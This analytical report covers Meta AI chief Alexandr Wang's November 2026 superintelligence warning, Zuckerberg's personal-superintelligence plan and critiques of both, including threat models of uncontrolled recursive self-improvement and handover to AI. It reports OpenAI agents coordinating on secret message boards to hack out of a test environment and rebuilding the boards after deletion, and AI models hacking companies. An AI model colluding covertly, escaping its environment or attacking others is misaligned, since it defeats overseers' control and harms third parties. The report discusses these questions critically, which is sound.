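# Meta's commercial position and Alexandr Wang's superintelligence warning of November 2026

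## What Wang wrote, and who he is at Meta

Alexandr Wang is the chief AI officer of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. On 22 November 2026 he posted an essay of about 800 words, "Superintelligence is Arriving", on X. He predicted that AI would surpass people in almost every field, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, and criticised his own industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable. He was responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival AI company, had found with Anthropic's model Claude and released two days earlier.

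The essay spread quickly. GenK's *Siêu trí tuệ đang tới* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the essay, gives about 7.7 million views, 31,000 likes and more than 5,000 reposts after a day. Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026), in Fortune, cites a count by The Next Web of more than 8 million views in the first half-day. The figures are inconsistent, since the later count is lower, but both are near eight million. X counts a view when the post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read the whole essay is certainly lower.

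### Wang's position at Meta

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He mentions both places in the essay. Before Meta, he founded Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with labelled examples to train their models. He was 29 when he wrote the essay, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026).

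Wang came to Meta through a deal in June 2025, when Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, valuing the company at about $29 billion. That month he became Meta's first chief AI officer, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026), and took charge of Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the division that builds Meta's most capable AI. MSL makes the Muse models and the Muse personal AI agent, which Meta launched in September 2026. Lichtenberg describes the Scale AI deal as the moment when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, put Wang at the centre of the company's AI effort. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect a big year for "delivering personal superintelligence", Meta's name for its aim of giving each person a very capable agent that works on that person's own goals.

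Wang therefore has a different standing from the researchers who have left AI companies and then warned about them. He was still in his post, and his division exists to build the technology he described.

### The terms he uses

Superintelligence, which Wang also calls ASI (artificial superintelligence), means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but nobody calls them superintelligent, because they can only play chess. At one point Wang imagines a system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". No scale exists for measuring such a multiple, so the figure effectively means "far beyond us".

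Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, means AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Traditionally, people at an AI company think of an idea, write the code to test it, run the experiment on a large cluster of chips, interpret the result and decide what goes into the next model. If a model can do all of that work, a better model is also a better researcher and can build a still better one. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, an essay written in San Francisco eleven days before Wang's, reports that many people there thought RSI might be only months away. Sunil (2026), in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* for The American Bazaar, notes that AI safety advocates have long seen RSI as a tipping point after which humanity could lose control of the technology. People who do the research themselves have many chances to notice that a model is turning out badly,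 and they lose most of those chances when they leave the research to the models.

A handover is the passing of control over society from people to AI systems, by choice or by drift. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a critique of Anthropic's chief executive, Williams (2026) uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity ought to give an all-powerful AI the final say over its future. A handover by drift could happen without this belief, if companies and governments delegated one decision after another because the AI decides better or faster, until nobody could take the decisions back. Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who was resigned to permanent rule by a benevolent AI. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it was too late to stop superintelligence. Wang criticizes his industry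 for this kind of resignation.

### The proof that set it off

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. Primes become sparser as numbers grow, but irregularly. Riemann tied their distribution to the points where the zeta function equals zero, and conjectured that all these points, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set, lie on a single line. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

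On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's technical staff, released a 17-million-line proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step of an argument follows from earlier ones. He said that he guided Claude to the right approach, and that Claude then "began to leave me in awe".

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. The communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, had accepted it.

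Wang was thus writing about an established result. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, wrote in Newsweek on 23 November that nobody had checked Alpöge's work, although it had been verified two days earlier. Giella therefore treated the force of Wang's warning as dependent on a check that had already been done.

Mathematicians did not yet understand the proof that weekend. According to GenK, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said they did not know why the theorem was true, and predicted that people would make sense of the Lean code in a week or two. By 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI (Mowshowitz, 2026).

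### From a school contest to self-improving AI

Wang's argument starts with the AIME, an invitational mathematics contest for American high-school students. OpenAI's model o3 reached a near-perfect score on it in December 2024. Wang argues that the hardest AIME problems take more thought than most of the problems the best engineers and business people have to solve in a day. If so, models already had enough raw intelligence for most jobs at the end of 2024, but were held back by a lack of knowledge of particular trades. In his view, models filled those gaps over the next two years, nearly solving coding, gaining powerful hacking abilities, and learning to act as general-purpose agents.

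That reading is a little too simple, because models' reasoning also improved enormously over the same two years, from a contest for teenagers to the Riemann hypothesis. Some of the progress in coding probably came from better reasoning. Stronger reasoning supports Wang's conclusion, but its likely contribution to coding weakens the claim that intelligence had stopped being the bottleneck as early as 2024.

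He then ranks proving the Riemann hypothesis above anything people have done in "sheer intellectual might". The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) reproduces the passage at length. He calls building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison, and says his professors at MIT would agree that the hardest problems in almost any other field are easier. He argues that those fields have different obstacles, such as slow experiments, scarce data and long waits for feedback. Where AI still falls short of people, he thinks, it is already intelligent enough and lacks only specialist know-how, experimentation and what he calls "plumbing". By plumbing he means connecting a model to the tools and information that a job requires.

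Wang's argument depends mostly on the next step. He writes that AI research is much less demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, and that most researchers would agree. He says models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough" to automate all AI research, will be "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves, and will also speed up research in biology, weapons and economics.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, reached a similar conclusion from the same event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his reasoning that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including making better AI. Yudkowsky also argues that this proof is harder to dismiss than earlier successes as a famous problem that happened to suit AI, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the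 warning sign, more often than any other problem. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yates (2026), writing from outside the AI companies in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, also thinks the proof will mark the moment people realised AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

The inference is also most open to question when it comes to testing. A computer can check a Lean proof with little computing power, as many times as needed. Much of AI research is similar, because researchers can score new methods on a benchmark. But the value of some ideas becomes clear only in a large, expensive training run, and nobody has a reliable automatic test of whether a model is safe. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining obstacles, but he treats it as a delay and never estimates how long it will last. The human contribution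 to the proof matters too. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London whom GenK cites, gives the credit to Alpöge and none to Claude. Alpöge gives Claude far more credit, but he too says an expert chose the direction. The proof is strong evidence that models can do the hardest thinking in a research project, but weaker evidence that they can run the whole project alone, which automating "all" of AI research would require.

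### Control, and the charge of lazy thinking

Wang then turns from speed to oversight. Mathematicians had not yet digested the Riemann proof, and he expects nearly every field to face the same situation, with results arriving faster than people can understand or monitor them. The comparison was apt that weekend, but the shorter proof that followed within days complicates it, since AI can also help people catch up with what AI has produced. It is harder to say whether people can keep pace when such results come every day in every field.

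He then writes, in two sentences, that he finds it equally hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Both sentences are more guarded than some of the headlines, because Wang does not forecast that people will lose control. The first concerns only self-improvement with no constraints, so he might find a constrained kind acceptable. The second has no such qualification, and on its plain meaning, a superintelligence that capable would escape human control however carefully anyone had built it.

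Wang then rebukes the industry for "a particular form of lazy thinking", which holds that "ASI is inevitable" and that only safety remains to be worked out. The News International printed these words as Wang's own opinion, which reverses the meaning of the passage; Lichtenberg quotes them in context, as the view Wang rejects. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang continues. He objects that people who worry only about whether the machines will be benevolent have already conceded the question of who should be in charge.

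### What he predicts and what he asks for

Wang thinks the scientific and technical problems of making AI more capable are "likely solved", and he expects AI to automate its own development and to contribute more than people do to progress in most fields. He writes that how humanity acts in the coming year will greatly affect the world it ends up living in. None of the press accounts quotes a date for the arrival of superintelligence.

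His requests are much vaguer. He calls progress on safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and security extremely urgent. He wants the industry to think about how to proceed "thoughtfully" and to build technology that gives all humans more agency. He believes this is possible, but thinks AI companies would probably all have to leave what he calls the "default path" and behave quite differently. He doesn't ask for a law, a pause or a limit on any kind of research in the reports by Giella, Lichtenberg and Sunil, which quote him at some length. Kanchwala (2026), in the Free Press Journal article *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, points out that he also doesn't say whether Meta is on the default path.

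The vagueness leaves a problem open. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI leaders know people do not want a handover but have no better plan. Mowshowitz writes that the alternatives on offer are either worse or too unstable to last, and that the only workable way to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligent AI. Wang's second sentence about control leans toward this view, but his title announces that superintelligence is arriving, and he does not ask anyone to stop building it.

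### The reply to Jon Favreau

The essay drew alarmed responses from the American left and right. Jon Favreau, a podcaster and former chief speechwriter to President Obama, called it madness and urged elected officials to do everything they could to stop AI companies from handing control of humanity to machines. Wang replied on X that his warning was not unique, that "this path is not inevitable", and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done. Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model for months, he noted, and Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies, Meta included, to devote the vast majority of their compute (the processing capacity AI runs on) to serving customers rather than to RSI.

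It is unclear from the reply what Wang thinks people can still avoid. Giella took him to mean superintelligence itself, and Wang's attack on the phrase "ASI is inevitable" supports that reading. But Wang wrote "this path" in the reply, which, given the essay's title, better fits a narrower claim that superintelligence is coming and people can still choose who controls it. A company could accept the narrower claim and keep building, but if it accepted the broader one, it would have to consider stopping.

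In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the Meta AI chief in charge of the company's most advanced models, wrote that people might not be able to control what the industry was building. Three months earlier, Zuckerberg had complained in an essay that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom". Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, largely for AI.

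## Meta's own account of how the warning fits its plans

In his reply to Favreau, Wang cited Zuckerberg's call for AI companies to devote most of their compute to customers. That call connects the warning to Meta's business. Meta describes the danger as AI that improves itself and decides what is good for people, and the remedy as AI that each person directs. By this reasoning, a company that supplies billions of people with personal agents is building the remedy, and the more compute those people use, the less is left for AI to improve itself. On this account, Meta was already working on the problem Wang described in November.

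Zuckerberg had published parts of the argument over the previous sixteen months, and Wang had helped to write the first version.

### From the 2025 memo to the August essay

That first version is Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short memo that Zuckerberg signed on 30 July 2025. He began by writing that Meta had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" over the previous few months, and that superintelligence was now in sight but what people would direct it towards was still open. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally at automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligence of their own to help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends, often through glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. In two sentences on the risks, he promised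 rigour about safety and care about which models Meta would publish.

Wang told the podcaster David Senra that he, his colleague Nat Friedman and others helped write the memo, in close discussion with Zuckerberg. Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) carries the interview in Chinese. Wang said the memo's central question was how to build powerful AI that really improves each person's life, and he called this MSL's mission. His account makes it less likely that he meant his November essay as an attack on Meta's plan, though he could have changed his mind after the Riemann proof.

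Not everyone believed the memo. *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*, a 2025 critique in Transformer, blamed Meta's troubles in AI on leaders who had failed to see the future coming. The memo gave such doubts some support. Zuckerberg predicted in it that people would spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, which is a modest change to expect from a technology smarter than any person.

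By the summer of 2026 Zuckerberg was making larger claims. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the "defining question of our age" was who would have access to superintelligence, and not whether anyone would build it, as Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reported on 28 July. On 10 August he followed the article with a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He again asked who will have access to superintelligence, and also what people will direct it towards, but he left out the remark about whether it will exist. He spent about half of the essay on risks, including people losing control of AI.

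### The three principles

Zuckerberg's first principle is that prosperity comes from empowering individuals. He argues that big steps forward rarely come from established institutions alone, citing the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop and Michael Faraday, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity. He also argues that history has produced no single objective answer to what makes a good life, so neither a superintelligence nor a small group of experts should choose one for everybody. Even a well-meaning AI ruler would have to rank some people's values above others'. This argument is close to Wang's objection to a handover.

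The second is that superintelligence should mainly invent things, and only secondarily automate existing work. A person can ask only so many questions in a day, but an AI could keep inventing things on that person's behalf. Zuckerberg argues that because compute is finite, a company that uses it to automate a job gives up the inventions that compute could have produced. If the inventions are worth more, companies will put their compute there, and people's abilities may grow faster than their jobs disappear. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* offers a counterexample from Meta's own accounts. Meta's Advantage+, which automates work media buyers used to do in planning campaigns, had reached more than $75 billion a year in revenue. One product cannot settle a forecast about the whole economy, but automation has paid extremely well in advertising, the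 business Meta knows best.

Zuckerberg bases safety on the third principle, a balance of power, and uses that phrase 23 times by PPC Land's count. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same comparison for business competition and for cybersecurity, where a single owner could break into almost any system but universal ownership would improve defences everywhere. He concludes that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", and that the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons. He names no rival, but according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, OpenAI and Anthropic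 had both recently held back models that were good at hacking.

Zuckerberg also redefines an aligned agent as one that shares its user's goals rather than its maker's, within legal and safety limits. He reasons that people will not trust an agent that works against them, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He reasoned similarly when he rejected a coordinated slowdown in September. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) reports his argument that companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make AI safe.

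This inference is weak. Wide adoption shows that people find a product useful and haven't noticed it harming them enough to make them leave. About 3.6 billion people use a Meta app every day, yet New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children, as Platformer points out. User numbers would be even weaker evidence about a flaw that appears only once an AI becomes much more capable.

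### The agent, the free tier and the auction

Zuckerberg promises an agent that would work around the clock on its owner's health, relationships, career, finances and household. Its owner could reach it through any device, and a fully private mode would keep even Meta from seeing the owner's information. He writes that his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, and plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends. The Muse agent followed a month later.

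Such an agent needs extensive access to a person's life. Wang told Senra that Friedman had tried an earlier agent, OpenClaw, and told it he wanted to drink more water. The agent used his cameras to check whether he was drinking and praised him when he did. Wang described the experience as both exciting and frightening.

Billions of people would get a free version. Those who wanted more compute would pay for it through what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism". Meta already auctions the limited space for ads in people's feeds. Advertisers state what a result such as a sale is worth to them, and the system favours the ads predicted to produce the most value. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, Zuckerberg said he expected more of Meta's products for businesses to work the same way. A business would pay only when its agent achieved a result,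 and over time this would let Meta "run an efficient auction over our compute".

In a hypothetical example, a hotel pays Meta $40 per booking and its agent succeeds in half of its attempts, so each attempt brings in $20 on average. A shop pays $15 per sale and its agent succeeds nine times in ten, so each attempt brings in $13.50 on average. If both attempts need the same amount of compute, Meta earns more by running the hotel's agent first. If the hotel's attempt needs twice as much compute as the shop's, it brings in only $10 for the compute that would earn $13.50 from the shop, so the shop's agent goes first.

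Zuckerberg has said less about how individuals would bid, and PPC Land notes that he gives no parameters for the auction. He promises that everyone will pay the lowest price possible and that capacity will go to whatever people collectively find most valuable. Both promises could hold in the usual economic sense if Meta set the price just high enough to match demand to capacity. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. On the July call, Zuckerberg said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", so the price of extra compute could be high.

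This matters for the safety argument as well as for fairness. With an auction, each side in a lawsuit would have a superintelligent lawyer, but the richer side could buy much more of its lawyer's thinking. PPC Land observes that Zuckerberg compares a single owner with universal access and never considers access that is broad but unequal. How unequal access became would depend largely on the size of the free tier, which he does not specify.

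Zuckerberg told investors that other companies were offering to rent Meta's compute at a significant premium over its cost, but that he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence". A company that sells a completed booking can charge according to what the booking is worth to the hotel, instead of earning the market rent for its chips. An auction would also move the chips to the best-paying work as demand changed. Zuckerberg did not estimate how much it would earn. In October, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), he said he planned to make the Muse agent ten times as efficient in its use of compute within a year, with large profits possible within several years.

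The auction gives Meta a commercial reason to do part of what its safety argument requires, since compute that serves a customer cannot train a self-improving model at the same time. But if Meta expects a better model to earn more next year than customers will pay for compute today, it has a commercial reason to use that compute for research instead. Zuckerberg told investors it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's compute for a short-term profit when the company could build intelligence on top of it.

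### What the August and November texts share

Much of Wang's essay closely matches Zuckerberg's August essay. Both men reject the idea that a benevolent AI should rule, and both complain that the industry treats safety as a technical problem to solve on the way to building such an AI. According to IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang wrote that there was "much more at stake" than making superintelligence safe. Giella quotes him asking for technology that would deliver a "positive future for humanity" and give everyone "greater agency and empowerment". Zuckerberg had subtitled his essay "The Path to a Positive AI Future" and made individual empowerment its first principle.

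Zuckerberg and Wang also both fear self-improving AI, which Zuckerberg had described more concretely. In his account, such an AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". Wang's first sentence about control, on "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, could summarize that passage.

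Zuckerberg's complaint about doom conflicts with Wang's warning less than it first appears. His next sentence is about people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance but still rush to build it, and he then criticises those who think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He lists keeping control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta is working on, and does not dismiss the risk of losing it. Zuckerberg is far more optimistic than Wang, since he expects some of the most amazing decades in history and Wang can hardly picture people staying in charge. But someone could believe both that the danger is serious and that personal AI is the way out of it.

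Other claims are harder to reconcile. In July Zuckerberg set aside the question of whether superintelligence will exist, and in November Wang called it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable. They agree only if Wang meant that people can still choose who controls it. Zuckerberg also wrote that any lab that does not let its AI direct substantial compute towards improving itself "will inherently fall behind", so Meta must allocate enough to stay competitive. This sounds much like the default path that Wang wants the industry to leave. It fits Wang's view only if limiting self-improvement to a minority of compute is enough of a constraint.

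The deepest conflict is between Zuckerberg's plan, which requires each person to direct a superintelligence, and Wang's doubt that people could control one far more capable than they are. If nobody can control such a system, giving everybody a copy does not help. Meta can avoid the contradiction by using "personal superintelligence" to mean something much weaker, such as an agent that plans recipes and orders the ingredients. But then the agents people control would have to withstand a far stronger system that people do not control.

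### Whether spreading AI widely keeps it under control

Zuckerberg's three comparisons, about the lawyer, cybersecurity and business, are good arguments against letting one person or company have superintelligence alone. But they vary only the number of people who own an AI, and they assume that each owner can control it, which Wang doubts.

Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes a similar objection. He writes that Zuckerberg redefines safety as who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems they build. He adds that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that leaves no chance to learn from mistakes, such as an engineered pandemic. Zuckerberg proposes that labs keep reducing the biological risks from their models and that governments control harmful materials and speed up new treatments. But he would adjust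 the strategy only "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge".

Zuckerberg argues that no single AI could take over, even if it escaped its owners' control, because many agents with different goals would compete and check one another, as people and firms do in an economy. He says it would also help if several labs built models with different values. The argument has some merit, because an AI that tried to seize control would face other capable AIs working for people who opposed it.

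However, the checks would depend on the agents failing in different ways. A billion agents running on the same Muse model would share its flaws, even if each served a different person. Agents can also cooperate. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents set up secret message boards to coordinate hacking their way out of a test environment, and rebuilt the boards after OpenAI deleted them, Platformer reports. Those agents came from a single developer, so the episode offers little evidence about agents from rival labs, but Meta's agents would come from a single developer too. The episode also supports Zuckerberg's worry about models that labs keep to themselves, because the agent that went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was internal. Wider release might expose such behaviour sooner, but it would also give a faulty model many more chances to do harm.

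His second safeguard is the division of compute. He writes that people must direct the significant majority of intelligence, but he asks companies to commit the significant majority of compute, and the two could differ greatly. By his own figure, a self-improving AI with a hundredfold gain in efficiency would slightly outweigh the other 99% of the world's compute while using 1%. If companies gave 80% of compute to people's goals and 20% to self-improvement, and only the second part became 100 times as efficient, people would direct 80 units of intelligence against 2,000. They would keep their majority only if their own agents received the improvements almost as quickly as the self-improving AI did.

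Meta could try to ensure that by releasing each improved model to everyone without delay, which fits Zuckerberg's opposition to delays. But people's agents would then run on models that the self-improving AI had designed, so people would be safe only if someone could check those models. Zuckerberg accepts that such an AI would be "directing and advancing its own goals". He thinks this is not harmful in itself while the balance of power favours people, and he asks labs to monitor the AI's objectives and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. He doesn't explain how people would recognise harmful behaviour in a system cleverer than they are, or how they would stop it.

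Directing an agent may also involve little understanding of what it does. In an October interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg said that his agent coaches him in martial arts between rounds by writing its own software to process the video from his gym. He sees none of the code, and he expects that everyone will soon be writing large amounts of code without knowing it. This is harmless in a gym, but as the tasks grow, people will choose the goals and understand less and less of how their agents pursue them. Personal agents could then bring the flood of poorly understood results that Wang fears into ordinary life, and could also lead to a handover by drift if people delegate enough of their decisions.

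Spreading superintelligence widely is therefore a credible way to keep power from concentrating in a few people's hands, but it protects against losing control to AI only if people already know how to control the AI they are spreading.

### Power on one company's servers

Critics doubted that Meta's plan would spread power even among people. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* supports the aim of widening individual agency but objects that "access is not power", because an agent supplied by one of the world's largest platforms does not give its user control over AI. *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, whose title adds "Meta" to Zuckerberg's, compares the offer to "a terminal to the king's computer". It also argues that AI controlled by an elite and AI distributed by Meta are not the only options, since governments could require independent audits, make companies liable for harm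 and fund public research.

The objection is strong because the company that runs the servers can change the model, raise the price, shrink the free tier or switch the agent off. If billions of people rely on their agents for money, work and health, that gives one company a lot of power, even if it never looks at their data.

Others questioned Zuckerberg's motives. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* called the future he described "primarily good for Meta", and the Platformer columnist noted that his policy proposals, such as faster approval of data centres and fewer limits on training data, match the company's commercial interests. Austin, a former Meta vice president of civil rights, found the essay refreshing at first glance but wondered "which Mark Zuckerberg wrote it" in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026).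 The timing was also awkward because a Meta model had hacked another company days before, according to the headline of Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). These criticisms weaken Meta's argument less than the criticism about servers does, because a proposal can serve a company and still be right.

Three commitments Meta made in August come closest to answering that objection. The private mode would protect what people tell their agents, but it would not give them a say over the model or its price. Open weights go further, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without Meta. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta said it was opening the weights of Muse Glimmer and would do the same for a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Users can alter Muse Glimmer but do not get everything Meta used to make it, as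 The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* explains. Open weights would also make it harder for Meta to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous. Most people lack the hardware to run a large model, so they would probably still depend on Meta or another large provider.

The third commitment concerns Zuckerberg's own power. He wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed, and he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. He conceded that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", but argued that the chief executives of all frontier labs have extensive authority over releases. As he described it, the directors' power covers only releases, so they might never review a model that Meta used internally to improve its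 own successors, although self-improvement is the danger that both he and Wang describe.

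## The charge that the warning contradicts Meta's conduct

In September 2026, about ten weeks before Wang's essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of their strongest models' capabilities. The heads of several rival labs supported him, but Zuckerberg did not. In October, he said Meta's models might soon improve noticeably faster.

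Critics can accuse Meta of hastening the danger that its AI chief describes. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) and *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) supplied the main arguments before Wang's essay appeared, so both discuss Zuckerberg rather than Wang. Wang's warning made those arguments harder for Meta to dismiss because he is in charge of its models.

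### Why Zuckerberg refused

Amodei's three-step plan included a slowdown coordinated by companies and countries, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, soon backed the idea, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). The proposal came after that summer's hacks by OpenAI models, while Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, was accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

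Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports Amodei's argument that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. Amodei was not asking for a halt, but if he is right, companies could earn much more from the models they already have, and a slowdown would cost them less than it seems.

Zuckerberg replied on X on 15 September without naming Anthropic. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace, and can do so by itself. He repeated his August argument that people won't want agents that work against them, and pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm. He cited Meta's delay of the Muse agent as an example, writing, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." As an alternative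 to pacing, he proposed that companies commit most of their compute to serving people.

He told NBC News later that month that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination", because a lab can take the time it needs "when it sees that there are issues". In October he spoke to the Financial Times about the release of Muse Wonder, and Forlini reports that he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. 金融界's *新模型提振信心 扎克伯格：已在AI前沿追上对手、模型开发或明显加快* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he declined to give his "P(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He preferred to think of AI as a technology that ordinary safeguards can control, and thought it was a mistake to treat it like a person with a will of its own.

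Reasonable arguments support this position. A lab that finds a fault can stop the same day, without waiting for its competitors or for China. A pact among a few companies on how fast AI may advance would also give them a lot of power over everyone else, which Zuckerberg had argued against in August.

However, a lab can only pause over problems it notices. Wang expects AI to produce results faster than people can understand or monitor them, and a lab might then see nothing wrong until it was too late to pause. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds a view close to Zuckerberg's and puts it more bluntly. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him saying that companies should pause if a product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". Wang's worry about monitoring is a good reason for companies to pace the frontier, which would mean slowing down before anyone had found a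 fault, so that there was time to look for one.

Liability works best for harms that a court can price afterwards. In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states over harm to children and teenagers on its platforms. A sum that large gives any company a reason to be careful, but the states acted after the alleged harm had happened. If people lost control of a superintelligence, the damage could exceed the value of the company responsible, and there might be nobody able to make that company pay.

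### What Meta was speeding up

Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had caught up with its rivals and had started on the next stage, and he hinted at higher spending, 金融界 reports. In September he had said that Meta was building a five-gigawatt training cluster, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. He thought that enough compute could achieve artificial general intelligence (AI that outdoes people at most tasks) by brute force, according to 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse*, a Chinese report on that interview.

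Wang took part in these decisions, so he was warning about a race in which he had helped to make one of the largest investments. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, Zuckerberg recalled asking him, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" while preparing at the end of 2025 to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models.

Forlini writes that the success of Meta's Muse agent compelled OpenAI to unveil a rival product, Dots. This is direct evidence that Meta can push another lab to respond, though only in consumer products, which companies can build on models they already have. Such competition might even draw compute away from RSI, as Zuckerberg hopes. Muse Wonder fits the charge better, because Meta kept the model's weights closed and planned to sell the strongest version directly to businesses, in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic.

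Zuckerberg also seemed much less struck than Wang by AI's progress in mathematics. OpenAI had announced in September that an unreleased model had solved one of the field's greatest problems. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that he didn't know what this meant for society, since AI could do such mathematics but still could not reliably provide customer support to everyone. Six weeks later, Wang dismissed such gaps as matters of know-how, plumbing and experimentation. The two men may disagree about how close the danger is, which would explain part of the mismatch between the essay and the company's plans.

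### How one company can undo a slowdown

Forlini borrows the term "weakest link" from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If every company except Meta agreed to slow down, the slowdown would be only as effective as Meta allowed. She quotes an X user who wrote that "one defection breaks the entire strategy", because everyone else then has to accelerate or lose their lead. By the same logic, some of the sceptics she cites think Chinese companies would have to join too.

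Meta could undo a slowdown by building the dangerous AI itself, whatever its rivals did, or by frightening them into abandoning the slowdown. It could build the AI first only if it was close to the frontier. A company a year behind could race for a year before reaching the point where the others had slowed down. But Meta could frighten its rivals earlier, as soon as they thought it was about to catch up.

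Yank-Jacobs worries mostly about the pressure on rivals. Anthropic has tried for years to create a "race to the top", in which it builds the best AI under the highest standards and other companies have to match its safety. If a major rival gains ground by putting speed and scale before safeguards, companies that commit to safety risk falling behind. Yank-Jacobs argues that Zuckerberg's opinions might not have mattered when Meta lagged, but that Meta is now capable enough to create that pressure.

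He adds that Zuckerberg has influence in Washington and wrote the voluntary safety statement that the labs' chief executives signed at the White House in September. 金融界 credits Zuckerberg with a key role in the accord, but notes critics' complaint that it falls far short of formal global governance. Zuckerberg joined his competitors in this statement of principles two weeks after he had rejected a shared limit on speed.

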